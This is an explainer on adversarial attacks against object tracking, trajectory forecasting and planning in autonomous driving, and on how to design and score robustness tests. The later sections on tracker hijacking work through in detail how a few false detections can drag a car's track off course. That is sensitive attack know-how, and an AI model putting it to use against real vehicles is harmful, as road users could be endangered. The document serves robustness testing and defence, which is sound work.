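# Adversarial perturbations of object tracking and trajectory prediction in driving

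## How a driving system turns tracked objects into a planned path

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning model's input or internal numbers, computed to make the output as wrong as possible. A familiar example is invisible noise added to a photograph that makes an image classifier fail. In a self-driving car, noise can be added in other places. The car keeps a running record of where each nearby vehicle has been, forecasts where that vehicle will go next, and plans its own path around the forecast. A slight change to the record can distort the forecast, which may then distort the plan.

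Following one neighbouring car through the system shows where an adversarial perturbation could enter. Suppose this car is slightly ahead of the self-driving car, in the lane to its left, and travelling at 10 metres per second. The self-driving car is called the ego vehicle, and every other moving car, cyclist or pedestrian is called an agent.

### From boxes to a forecast

First, a neural network detects objects by turning the sensor data of one moment into a list of boxes, each with a position, a size, a heading and a confidence score. Some systems use lidar (laser ranging) and radar as well as cameras, but UniAD, the model introduced in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), uses only cameras. The list doesn't link an object's box in this frame to its box in the last one.

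A conventional tracker connects the new boxes to the cars it is already tracking. It extrapolates where each car should be by now, then pairs these expected positions with the boxes, typically by choosing the pairing with the smallest total distance. If the neighbouring car's expected position is 30 centimetres from a new box, the box almost certainly belongs to that car. A filter then combines the expected and measured positions into an updated position and speed. The resulting sequence of states, all under one identity number, is the car's track. A box with no partner starts a new track, while a track with no box is kept for a while in case the car is only hidden. Hu and colleagues' UniAD removes a track once its confidence score has stayed below 0.35 for two seconds, so a car that passes behind a lorry can keep its identity. When the pairing is wrong, the track may jump from one car to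 another, and its history then contains the movements of both.

The forecaster's input is the last few seconds of the track, called the observed history. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) write an agent's state at time $t$ as $s_t$, which contains its coordinates and optional features such as heading. At every frame, the forecaster takes the $L_I$ most recent states, $s_{t-L_I+1},\dots,s_t$, and predicts the next $L_O$.

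The length of these windows depends on the dataset. nuScenes is a public collection of real drives with camera, lidar and radar recordings, maps and labelled objects. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used 4 past states and 12 future ones from it, at two per second, or about two seconds of past motion and six of future motion. From ApolloScape, a collection of urban driving tracks that they used without a map, they took three seconds of past motion and three of future motion. The nuScenes input has only four points, and at two per second, moving one of them half a metre forward changes the car's apparent speed over the adjoining half-second by one metre per second.

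Such a history can't settle whether the neighbour will stay in its lane or cut in, so most current forecasters output several futures with a probability for each. UniAD predicts six per agent. The planner then has to find a path for the ego vehicle that suits those futures, the road layout and the route. Hu and colleagues describe the traditional industrial planner as a set of if-else rules that act on detections and forecasts. Such a planner slows down if a likely future puts the neighbour in the ego vehicle's lane two seconds from now.

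### Positions or feature vectors

A modular stack uses a separate model for each of these steps. Its modules exchange quantities that a person can read, such as boxes, positions and speeds, so a tester can state a perturbation in metres. But the planner has no access to the sensor data. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *VAD* that the planning stage cannot detect or correct perception errors.

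End-to-end models train the whole chain as one network. The name suggests a single opaque block, but many of them keep the old division of labour. In a simplified form of the notation of Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, the planned path $y$ for sensor data $x$ is

$$y = f_{\text{plan}}\big(f_{\text{pred}}(f_{\text{perc}}(x))\big),$$

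with one or more modules at the perception and prediction stages. What changes is the traffic between them, which now consists of vectors that the network has learned.

UniAD first merges its camera images into a bird's-eye-view grid of 200 by 200 cells, each about half a metre wide and represented by a vector of 256 numbers. The tracking module extracts information from this grid using queries, which are also vectors of 256 numbers. Through a process called attention, the network compares each query with the vectors in the grid and adds up their contents, weighted by how well they match. Detection queries find agents that have just appeared. Once a query has found an agent, it becomes a track query, which UniAD carries into the next frame and updates there. Because the same query represents the agent in each frame, UniAD doesn't need a separate step to pair new detections with existing tracks.

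So UniAD's forecaster gets no list of past positions for the neighbour. It gets the car's current location and one vector that mixes appearance with motion so far. Four kinds of information flow between the modules:

| What flows | From | To | Form in UniAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent features | Tracking | Forecasting and occupancy | 256 numbers per agent |
| Map features | Mapping | Forecasting | 300 vectors for lanes, boundaries and crossings |
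| Predicted-state features | Forecasting | Occupancy | 256 numbers per agent, condensed from its six futures |
| The ego vehicle's intention | Tracking and forecasting | Planning | A query for the ego vehicle itself, after it has interacted with agents and map |

The occupancy module in this table predicts which cells of the grid other agents will fill over the next two seconds. The planner combines the ego vehicle's intention with a route command (left, right or straight on), consults the bird's-eye-view grid and drafts a path $\hat\tau$ of six points over three seconds. It then corrects the draft by solving

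$$\tau^* = \arg\min_\tau\; \lambda_{\text{coord}}\lVert \tau-\hat\tau\rVert_2 + \lambda_{\text{obs}}\sum_t D(\tau_t,\hat O^t).$$

The first term keeps the final path $\tau^*$ close to the draft. In the second term, $D$ grows as the point $\tau_t$ gets closer to cells that the occupancy forecast $\hat O^t$ marks as occupied. Hu and colleagues give the second term five times the weight of the first.

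This means information about the neighbouring car can reach the plan by several routes. One is the ego vehicle's query, which interacts with the agent features inside the forecaster. Another is occupancy, which seems to matter a good deal for safety. In Hu and colleagues' ablations on nuScenes, adding occupancy to tracking, mapping and forecasting reduced the average collision rate from 0.72% to 0.43%. The third is the grid, which bypasses the tracker. In one scene they show, the tracker missed two vehicles, but the planner's attention still fell on both. A test that adds noise only to the agent features therefore leaves the planner with a clean copy of the scene, which may partly explain a mild result.

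VAD, by Jiang and colleagues, represents the road and the agents' motion as sets of vectors, without an occupancy grid. A query for the ego vehicle attends first to the agent queries and then to the map queries, and a small network turns the result and the route command into a path. VAD also forecasts several possible paths for each agent, with a probability for each, but it uses these decoded paths only during training. A penalty then applies whenever the planned path comes closer than a set distance to the most probable path of a nearby agent. Editing the decoded forecasts while VAD drives would therefore not change the plan, but noise on the agent features would affect it directly.

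### The worst change within a budget

Let $f_\theta$ be a model with parameters $\theta$, and let the loss $\mathcal L$ measure how far its output lies from the truth $y$. Training lowers the loss by adjusting $\theta$. An attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and looks for the addition $\delta$ to the input that raises the loss most:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\epsilon} \mathcal L\big(y, f_\theta(x+\delta)\big).$$

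The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ limits each entry of $\delta$ separately when $p=\infty$, and the overall length of $\delta$ when $p=2$. The input $x$ can be an image, the neighbour's four past positions, or the 256 numbers of its agent features. Budgets for these inputs are hard to compare. Half a metre is a familiar distance, but a budget of 0.1 in feature units is hard to interpret without knowing how much the feature vector normally varies from one frame to the next. The attacker also chooses the loss, and may want a large forecast error in any direction or a specific error, such as a forecast that drifts to the right.

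Nobody can usually solve this maximisation exactly, so attackers follow the gradient, the list of slopes $\nabla_x\mathcal L$ that gives the effect on the loss of a tiny change in each input number. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Zhang, Wang and colleagues credit to Goodfellow, takes one step and spends the whole budget on it:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal L(y, f_\theta(x))\big).$$

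FGSM moves every number up or down by $\epsilon$, whichever raises the loss. If the budget $\epsilon$ is 0.5 metres and the gradient for one past position of the neighbour is $(0.2, -3.0)$, FGSM moves that position 0.5 metres forward and 0.5 metres to the right (taking left as positive). The two shifts are the same size even though the sideways slope is fifteen times as steep.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), which the same authors credit to Madry, takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

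$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal L(y, f_\theta(x^{(k)}))\big)\Big).$$

The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ pulls the result back inside the budget around the original $x$. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and a gradient that keeps its sign, the sideways shift in the example would be 0.2 metres, then 0.4, then 0.6, which the projection cuts to 0.5. The method is called gradient descent even though it increases the loss, because this is equivalent to descending on the negative of the loss. The gradient changes as the input moves, so PGD, which recomputes it at each step, tends to find more harmful perturbations than FGSM does. PGD can still get stuck on a local peak, so a harmful perturbation may exist even if PGD fails to find one.

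Both methods are white-box attacks because they need the model's gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only query the model and see its outputs, so they have to search by trial and improvement.

### Scoring the forecast, the track and the plan

Suppose the neighbouring car drives straight on for three seconds, and the forecaster has predicted two futures, each with one position per second. In the first, which has probability 0.7, the car drifts into the ego vehicle's lane, and the predicted positions are 0.4, 1.4 and 3.0 metres from the true ones. In the second, which has probability 0.3, the car stays in its lane, and the errors are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 metres.

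Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean of these distances, 1.6 metres for the first future and 0.5 for the second. Final displacement error (FDE) is the last distance, 3.0 metres for the first and 0.8 for the second. minADE is the lowest ADE among the predicted futures, here 0.5 metres. The miss rate is the share of agents for which even the best future has a final distance above a limit, which Hu and colleagues set at 2 metres. This forecast is not a miss, because its best future has a final distance of 0.8 metres.

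The forecaster scores well on minADE and miss rate, even though its most probable forecast wrongly has the neighbour cutting in. A planner that acts on that forecast will brake unnecessarily. A test of an attack should therefore also report the error of the most probable forecast. Zhang, Hu and colleagues measured this error when they tested Trajectron++, a forecaster with several outputs.

These forecasting errors can also be misleading for end-to-end models. Hu and colleagues compute them only for agents whose detected position is within a metre of the true one. If a perturbation makes the tracker lose the neighbour entirely, the average excludes it, and minADE might even improve.

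Tracking has its own scores. An identity switch occurs when a car's track changes its identity number or jumps to another car. AMOTA, average multi-object tracking accuracy, combines such switches with missed and false objects. At a confidence setting where the tracker finds a fraction $r$ of the $GT$ true objects (its recall), the score is

$$\text{MOTA}_r=\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{FP_r+FN_r+IDS_r-(1-r)\,GT}{r\,GT}\Big),$$

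where $FP_r$ counts false objects, $FN_r$ missed ones and $IDS_r$ identity switches. AMOTA is the average over a range of values of $r$. Take 100 true objects and a recall of 0.8, hence 20 misses, and add 10 false objects and 2 switches. The score is $1-(10+20+2-20)/80 = 0.85$.

This sum penalizes an identity switch no more than one stray box, even though a switch can combine two cars' histories into a single track that the forecaster then uses. AMOTA can therefore stay almost the same while identity errors increase sharply. Two of the UniAD variants that Hu and colleagues trained had AMOTA scores of 0.359 and 0.358, but one had 1,057 identity switches and the other had 641.

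A plan's L2 error is the distance between the planned position and the human driver's recorded position, usually measured at one, two and three seconds. If the ego vehicle brakes for the imaginary lane change and ends up 0.5, 1.5 and 4.0 metres behind the human driver at those times, the average error is 2.0 metres. Collision rate is the share of plans in which the ego vehicle's box overlaps another agent's recorded box, which does not happen in this example. One metric can improve while the other worsens. The occupancy correction in UniAD raised L2 error at one second from 0.44 to 0.54 metres but cut the collision rate at three seconds from 1.39% to 1.05%, so the plans were safer in that instance even though they followed the human driver less closely.

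Both are open-loop measures, so the planner's actions don't change the recording. On nuScenes, they also reward planners that make little use of their cameras. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GWMDriveVLA*, cite earlier findings that a simple network given only the ego vehicle's own status (its speed and the like) matches camera-based planners, and that camera-based planners barely get worse when their cameras are blanked. Jiang and colleagues cut VAD's average L2 error from 0.72 to 0.37 metres just by adding the ego vehicle's status as an input. A planner that relies this heavily on its own status will look robust to perturbed agents because it hardly uses what the attacker has changed.

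*Driving on Memory* (2026) describes how the main newer benchmarks score a planner. In NAVSIM, the planner produces a single four-second path from a real sensor frame. The score, PDMS, multiplies penalties for at-fault collisions and for leaving the drivable area by a weighted average of time to collision, progress and comfort. Other agents replay their recorded paths in the first version of NAVSIM but react in the second, which uses an extended score called EPDMS. Bench2Drive runs the planner in the CARLA simulator, with fresh sensor input after every planning step. This makes the test closed-loop, so a bad plan changes the situation the planner faces next.

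### How the leading systems of 2026 represent other agents

UniAD and VAD date from 2023. As of late 2026, other designs have the top scores, and the leading design varies by test. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), advises against naming a single best method, because a low L2 error on nuScenes, a high NAVSIM score and a high Bench2Drive score support different claims.

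Several of the top-scoring models on NAVSIM have no tracker. Fu and colleagues compared ten families of vision-language-action models, which start from a large model trained on images and text and learn to output a driving path. Their own DriveBase+ came first with a PDMS of 91.27 out of 100. It builds on ReCogDrive, which reads a single frame from the front camera, so it has no observed history, and anything it registers about our neighbour is spread through its image features. Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues (2026), in *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving*, describe DrivoR as state of the art. DrivoR condenses its view of the entire scene into 16 vectors. They used detected objects to teach it which scenes are alike, and its EPDMS on a hard part of NAVSIM's second version rose from 46.3 to 47.7, but the model does not use the detector's output when it drives. In *VITAL*, Liang,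 Liu and colleagues (2026) report that a model that plans mainly through predicted visual motion had the best overall NAVSIM results in their comparison.

Other systems retain representations of individual agents. ORION, the model studied in *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (2026), feeds several hundred object and map queries into a language model and decodes the path from one final vector. *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives each road user its own token, whose hidden state contains the model's information about that agent.

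*Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), from Waymo, which runs a large commercial fleet, describes an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects along with learned embeddings. *ML at Waymo* (2026), by Tsui, the company's head of machine-learning platform, includes a diagram in which the objects and embeddings both go into a decoder that produces driving actions and predictions for other agents. The diagram does not make clear how much the driving actions depend on the objects and how much on the embeddings, which a tester would need to know. DrivoR and ReCogDrive do not take tracks as input, so a test of either system has to begin with the images or the scene vectors.

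## Choosing what to perturb and what the test can show

A robustness test begins with choosing where to add the perturbation, because that affects what a forecast error shows. A two-metre error is a road hazard if a passing car can cause it, but the same error is probably a software problem if the attacker must first take over the ego vehicle's computer.

| Entry point | What an attacker needs | What a harmful perturbation proves |
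|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | An object or signal that reaches the sensors, or access to the data stream | The whole system can fail, though the cause may lie in any module |
| Detections | An object that fools the detector, or access to the software | The tracker turns false boxes into false motion |
| Tracker state | Access to the running software | Later modules are sensitive to wrong positions and speeds |
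| Agent features | Access to the running software | The connection from tracker to forecaster is weak |
| Predicted-state features | Access to the running software | Modules after the forecaster pass its errors on |
| Driven path | A vehicle, and a way to compute the path | Another road user can cause the error just by driving |
| Map | Access to the map server or the stored map | Small map errors can mislead the forecaster |

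### Who could reach each entry point

Some sensor attacks work from outside the car. *Off the Rails* (2026) covers a patch on a surface the cameras can see and digital noise in the images. In both cases, the attacker knows the planner's parameters. *AD2*, by Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, uses black-box attacks in the CARLA simulator: sound waves that blur the camera image, electromagnetic interference that distorts it, and digital noise that adds ghost objects. These perturbations pass through every module, so a crash is good evidence about the system as a whole but not about the tracker alone. Physical attacks on trackers are still rare. *Safety in Embodied AI*, a 2026 survey by Li, Zheng and colleagues, lists four attacks on multi-object trackers in its visual perception table, and only one is physical.

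In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), Mohan, Xie and colleagues perturb the positions, speeds and other quantities from which a model predicts the ego vehicle's path. They assume that the attacker has already bypassed or compromised perception. *RobustE2E* (2024) simulates a break-in of this kind on JetBot, a small robot car, with a hacker altering the images inside its software. An intruder with that much control could probably send false steering commands instead.

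Noise on internal features needs similar control, so its main use is to find weak connections between modules. *Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds noise to UniAD's images and to four kinds of internal feature. The resulting plans show how UniAD responds to corrupted features, but not that any real scene would produce them.

An adversarial driven path can make the forecast wrong even when the sensors and tracker work perfectly. The attacker needs a vehicle and either the forecaster's parameters or the ability to query it. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, note that an attacker without the gradients could compute the path on a substitute model. The attacker must also guess where other road users will be, but this seems to weaken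 the attack only slightly. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) replaced the true positions of other road users with forecasts in 75 ApolloScape scenes, the attack still caused errors 95% as large in GRIP++, a forecaster with a single output.

The black-box attack in *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) needs to know only whether the forecast error has passed a threshold, but finding that out requires comparing the forecast trajectory with the true one. An attacker driving next to a robotaxi can't see its forecasts and would at best notice whether it brakes.

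In *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks*, Zheng, Ying and colleagues (2023) object that an attack carried out by driving may endanger the attacker. Their attacker instead alters the map on the server that the ego vehicle downloads it from. Across four forecasters on nuScenes, their attacks raised average errors by 29% to 110%. For Trajectron++, the best of ten forecasts had an average displacement error of 2.37 metres on the clean map, 4.43 after a white-box attack and 2.71 after a black-box one.

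That white-box attack changed map pixels by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The true pixels are all exactly 0 or 1, so these changes are easy to remove. On ten scenes, a simple image filter reduced Trajectron++'s error under attack from 2.05 metres to 1.32, close to its error of 1.31 without an attack. Flipping at most 50 of the 10,000 pixels between 0 and 1 leaves no fractional values to filter out, and on the full set it still raised the error to 3.45 metres.

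### Budgets in metres and budgets in feature units

A tester can compare a perturbation limit in metres with the width of a lane. Zhang, Hu and colleagues allow each past position to move by up to 1 metre. Lanes in their datasets are about 3.7 metres wide and cars about 1.7, so a car in the middle of its lane can shift by about 1 metre before it reaches the line.

The attack also keeps speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration within three standard deviations of the dataset's mean, so the limits vary widely between datasets. Longitudinal acceleration can reach 9.9 metres per second squared on ApolloScape, roughly that of an emergency stop, but only 2.6 on nuScenes and 1.5 on NGSIM, a set of highway recordings. The same attack therefore has far more freedom on ApolloScape, and a larger error there doesn't necessarily mean a weaker model.

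Reporting results for several perturbation budgets is useful because a tester who knows the tracker's usual position error can then judge whether ordinary tracking mistakes are large enough to cause trouble. The white-box attack by Zhang, Hu and colleagues raised ADE on ApolloScape by 239% with a budget of 1 metre, and still raised it by 86% with a budget of 0.2 metres.

How a perturbation's size is measured also matters. Li, Yan and colleagues describe their perturbations as below 0.45 metres, but this is an average over the path, so single points may have moved further. They also call this figure a mean squared error, which would normally be in square metres. If so, the typical shift is the square root of that figure, or up to about 0.67 metres.

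The size of feature noise can't be checked against distances on a road. *RobustE2E* found no empirical guideline for it, so it applied its limit for images, 0.2, at every stage. Mohan and colleagues set one limit of 0.05 for all 97 numbers in their model's input, without rescaling them. If the inputs use the usual units, this limit is 5 centimetres for a position and about 3 degrees for a heading, both modest. But for lane curvature, a change of 0.05 per metre turns a straight lane into a bend with a radius of 20 metres. The attack also alters the numbers that record each object's class and whether the object exists.

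The models had final errors below 0.08 metres on clean input, and PGD raised these to as much as 8 metres. The total doesn't show how much of the error came from slightly misplaced cars and how much from the invented bend.

A better budget scales with the natural spread of each feature:

$$|\delta_j| \le c\,\sigma_j,$$

where $\delta_j$ is the change to feature $j$, $\sigma_j$ is that feature's standard deviation in ordinary driving, and $c$ is the same for all features. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 0.02 and another of 2. A uniform budget of 0.1 lets the first move by five standard deviations and the second by a twentieth of one. With $c = 0.5$, the limits become 0.01 and 1.

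Testers should preferably base the perturbation budget on how much one agent's features vary between frames. The spread across all agents would give a very large budget, because a lorry's features may differ from a cyclist's by much more than either changes in half a second. Even with the smaller budget, a perturbation can keep each feature within its normal range but produce a combination that never occurs in practice. To relate the budget to physical movement, a tester can move a car half a metre in the input and measure how far its feature vector moves.

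### Controls

The simplest control for an adversarial perturbation is random noise of the same size. *Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping*, a University of Waterloo thesis, compares the two on a model that predicts the steering angle in CARLA. Noise that followed the gradient increased the steering error by orders of magnitude, while equally large random noise had a negligible effect. If random noise had done similar damage, the finding would arguably have been worse, because ordinary sensor errors could then cause the failure.

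Random noise can have the same limit $\epsilon$ as an attack but a smaller typical size. PGD with sign steps tends to push most values of the perturbation to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. Noise drawn uniformly between those limits has a root-mean-square size of only about $0.58\,\epsilon$, so the comparison favours the attack. It is fairer to use noise that sets each value to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random. Random changes to a path should also obey the same limits on speed and acceleration as the attack.

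Two attacks can be compared fairly only if they have the same access to the model. Wang and colleagues report that adding noise at five points raised UniAD's average L2 error from 1.09 to 5.37 metres, while the stronger of two attacks on the images alone raised it to 2.90. But the first attack could also add noise at four interfaces between the model's modules. Its larger effect may be because those interfaces are weak, because its total noise budget was larger, or both.

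Li, Yan and colleagues gave every black-box method the same 1,000 queries per scene, which is a good control. But they ran their own attack first and used it to set the perturbation bounds for the others, so the methods are compared only at perturbation sizes that suit theirs.

Since PGD can get stuck, a tester should start it from several random points within the budget and keep the most harmful result. Each model and each attack should get the same number of starts. The number of steps also matters. *RobustE2E* used 5, Mohan and colleagues used 10, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues used up to 100. If doubling the steps or the starts still raises the error noticeably, the search isn't finished and the model may be less robust than it looks.

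### Which of the six forecasts to score

Suppose the neighbouring car in the lane to the left will drive straight on. The forecaster outputs six futures, and an attack changes their probabilities without moving any of the paths. The numbers here are invented:

| Predicted future | Final error (m) | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps lane, steady speed | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
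| Keeps lane, speeds up | 3.0 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Keeps lane, slows down | 3.2 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Cuts in ahead of the ego vehicle | 3.6 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Moves away to the left | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Brakes hard | 8.0 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The attack raises the error of the most probable forecast from 0.8 to 3.6 metres. The final error of the best of the six forecasts stays at 0.8 metres and the miss rate doesn't change, so neither score shows the attack's effect.

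Other scores reflect part of this. The probability-weighted average error rises from 2.0 to 3.3 metres. *Recover to Predict* (2026) uses a score that adds a penalty when the best forecast has a low probability. In its usual form the penalty is $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast's probability, so the score rises from 0.96 to 1.52. The penalty cannot exceed 1, however much the attack changes the probabilities.

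Published tests differ in which forecasts they count. Zhang, Hu and colleagues score the most probable forecast, as do Li, Yan and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues score the best of ten, and Schumann and colleagues average over all the forecasts in their attack objective. *Closing the Loop* (2025) gives the best of one and the best of six as the standard choices. To succeed under best-of-ten scoring, an attack must spoil all ten forecasts, whereas an attack on the most probable forecast may only need to change the ranking. The tester must also pick the most probable forecast again after the attack, because following the path that ranked first on clean input would give 0.8 metres in both columns.

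*Super Agents and Confounders* (2026) adds random noise to tracks and averages the absolute change in minADE. A forecast that improves by 0.3 metres then counts as much as one that gets 0.3 metres worse. This is a reasonable measure of sensitivity, but a tester measuring harm should keep the sign of the change.

Direction matters too. *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* (2021) points out that equally accurate forecasts can lead to vastly different outcomes. In the example, moving away to the left has nearly the same error as cutting in, but only cutting in puts the neighbour in the ego vehicle's way. Zhang, Hu and colleagues therefore also measure the average error in a chosen direction:

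$$D = \frac{1}{L_O}\sum_{t=1}^{L_O} (p_t - s_t)^{\top} r_t.$$

Here $p_t$ is the predicted position, $s_t$ the true position, $L_O$ the number of predicted steps, and $r_t$ a unit vector pointing left, right, forwards or backwards relative to the car's motion. They treat a deviation above 1.85 metres, half a lane, as likely to affect the ego vehicle's decisions. This is an estimate that only a test including the planner can confirm.

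### When the recorded future is no longer the right answer

Most tests change an agent's observed history and then compare the new forecast with the recorded path, even though that path followed from the original history.

Suppose the neighbouring car drives at a steady 10 metres per second, and the recording gives its position every half-second. The attack moves the latest position back by 0.5 metres, so the car seems to have slowed to 9 metres per second. A forecaster that extends this speed for three seconds puts the car 26.5 metres ahead of its unperturbed position. In the recording it is 30 metres ahead, so the final error is 3.5 metres.

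If the attack corrupted the tracker, the real car kept driving at 10 metres per second. The recording is still the right answer and the error is real, though the altered track caused it. If the attacker drove the altered path, the car really slowed down. To rejoin the recording half a second later, it would have to cover 5.5 metres in that time, speeding up from 9 to 11 metres per second at 4 metres per second squared. The forecast of 26.5 metres may then be reasonable.

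Zhang, Hu and colleagues reduce this problem by including three recorded positions on either side of the altered stretch when they check the motion limits. This example would violate their limits for nuScenes but not those for ApolloScape.

Schumann and colleagues describe a more serious case. An attacker planning to turn left at a junction alters its approach so that the forecaster predicts it won't turn. If the altered approach makes the turn physically impossible, the forecast is correct, but a test that still uses the recorded left turn would count the attack as successful. Schumann and colleagues therefore alter the future path as well, within limits that keep it drivable and preserve the original manoeuvre. *ControlledShifts* (2026) raises the related objection that in adversarial tests generally, a drop in accuracy may come from implausible simulated motion and not from a weakness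 in the model.

A quick check is to give the same altered history to a rule that assumes the latest speed continues. In the example, that rule's forecast also ends 3.5 metres short, so an equal error from a learned forecaster doesn't show a weakness specific to that forecaster.

### Checklist

- Name the entry point and the access it requires.
- Give the budget in metres, or relative to each feature's natural spread, and try several sizes.
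- Run random noise of equal size under the same motion limits.
- Give competing attacks equal access, budgets, queries and restarts.
- Score the most probable forecast as well as the best one, and state the direction of the error.
- For a driven path, check that the agent can still reach the future used as the right answer.
- When testing a defence, let the attacker know about it.

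## How false detections become false motion in the tracker

A detector's boxes jitter from frame to frame, disappear when a lorry blocks the view and sometimes appear where there is nothing. A tracker smooths out these faults so that the forecaster does not get a history full of jumps. But the same smoothing can turn one or two false boxes into a track that keeps drifting the wrong way after the detector has recovered.

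### One cycle of the tracker

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, attacked a tracker of the design they consider most common in research and in real systems. At every frame, the tracker predicts where each track should be and matches the predictions to the new boxes by overlap, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It rejects pairs that overlap too little. A Kalman filter, which weighs predictions against measurements, then corrects each matched track's stored velocity as well as its position. The tracker creates a track for an unmatched box only after the detector has found the object in $H$ frames, and deletes a track that has had no box for $R$ frames.

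Jia and colleagues cite recommended settings of 0.2 seconds for $H$ and two seconds for $R$, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second.

### How an offset turns into a speed

A camera box gives a position but no speed, so the filter has to infer speed from its own prediction errors. Let $z_t$ be the measured position, $p_t$ and $v_t$ the stored position and velocity, and $\Delta t$ the time between frames. In a simplified filter with fixed gains $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the prediction and its error are

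$$\hat p_t = p_{t-1} + v_{t-1}\Delta t, \qquad r_t = z_t - \hat p_t,$$

and the correction is

$$p_t = \hat p_t + \alpha\, r_t, \qquad v_t = v_{t-1} + \frac{\beta}{\Delta t}\, r_t.$$

When a car really starts to swerve, its detected boxes fall to one side of the predictions, and the filter corrects the velocity so the track can catch up. A false box on that side produces the same error $r_t$, so the filter makes the same correction.

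Suppose a tracker is following a car in the lane to the left, with $\Delta t = 0.1$ seconds, $\alpha = 0.5$ and a velocity gain of $0.2/\Delta t$, or 2 per second. The track is accurate until one false box appears 1 metre to the right of the car, towards the ego vehicle's lane. The filter halves this error, as intended, and moves the track only 0.5 metres. But it also gives the track a sideways speed of 2 metres per second. If nothing corrects the track, it will be $0.5 + 2 \times 3 = 6.5$ metres off after three seconds. A tracker with the recommended $R$ would delete the track after two seconds, when it is 4.5 metres off, but a forecaster that extends the current speed would immediately predict the full 6.5 metres.

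If the true boxes return at the next frame and match the track, the error soon fades. Positive values in this table point to the right:

| Time after the false box (s) | Position error (m) | Speed error (m/s) | Error of a 3-second constant-speed forecast (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 6.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | −0.65 | −1.9 |
| 1.0 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

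The correction overshoots. After 0.4 seconds the track is back in place, but its stored velocity points left, and the forecast is almost 2 metres off on the other side. A tester who looks only at tracked positions would miss these errors.

A false detection does lasting damage only if the true boxes stop matching the track. Suppose the car is 1.7 metres wide and the tracker accepts an overlap of 0.2 or more. Two boxes of this size offset sideways by $d$ metres have an overlap of $(1.7-d)/(1.7+d)$. The false box is 1 metre from the predicted position, so its overlap is 0.26 and it matches. In the next frame, the predicted position is 0.7 metres from the car, so the true box matches with an overlap of 0.42 and the track recovers.

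Now suppose a second false box appears instead, 1 metre beyond that predicted position. The track ends up 1.2 metres off, with a false speed of 4 metres per second. Its next prediction is 1.6 metres from the car, where the overlap with the true box is only 0.03. That is too little for the true box to match, so it can't correct the track.

### Tracker hijacking

Jia and colleagues call this tracker hijacking. Hiding a car from the detector achieves little, because the tracker keeps the track for $R$ frames without a box. At the recommended setting of $R$, an attacker would have to hide the car in 60 frames in a row, which requires a success rate of over 98% per frame. The hijacking attack instead erases the true box and creates a similar one, shifted to the side as far as possible while still matching the track.

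Once the track has moved far enough, the attack can stop. The hijacked track keeps its false velocity for up to two seconds, while the real car has no track until the detector has found it in six frames. A parked car's track may move into the road and make the ego vehicle brake unnecessarily. If the target is the car ahead, its track may move off the road, leaving the real car untracked for 0.2 seconds.

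Jia and colleagues tested the attack on recorded video with the YOLOv3 object detector. They drew 100 random clips from Berkeley Deep Drive, a large set of driving videos, and picked ten with a suitable parked car and ten with a suitable moving one. Hijacking took an average of two to three consecutive frames. With three attacked frames, it succeeded nearly 100% of the time, compared with at most about 25% for an earlier attack aimed only at detection. Hijacking took fewer frames for parked cars because they are already moving away relative to the ego vehicle, so a false velocity towards the middle of the road differs more from the velocity stored by the tracker.

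A hijack counted as successful if the target's true box matched no existing track after the attack stopped. The result is therefore about the tracker, which was tested on 20 hand-picked clips without a forecaster or planner. The attack changed pixels in the recordings, so the study doesn't show how well a printed patch would work on a real car.

### Which tracker settings matter

The gains determine how much of a false offset enters the track. A Kalman filter calculates them partly from a setting called the measurement noise covariance. When this is high, the filter gives more weight to its own prediction and less to the new box. A higher setting can still make hijacking easier. In Jia and colleagues' results for a single attacked frame, hijacking succeeded 50% of the time at a setting of 0.1 and 30% at 0.01. A tester should therefore measure the effect of this setting on the actual tracker.

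A long $R$ preserves a car's identity while a lorry hides it, but it also makes a hijacked track last longer. A short $R$ makes a car much easier to hide. At $R = 5$, which Jia and colleagues also tested, an attacker needs to hide the car for only five frames. Hijacking still took two to three frames on average, so a shorter $R$ limits how long the false track lasts but doesn't make it harder to create. A higher $H$ filters out more false objects but leaves a real car untracked for longer after a hijack.

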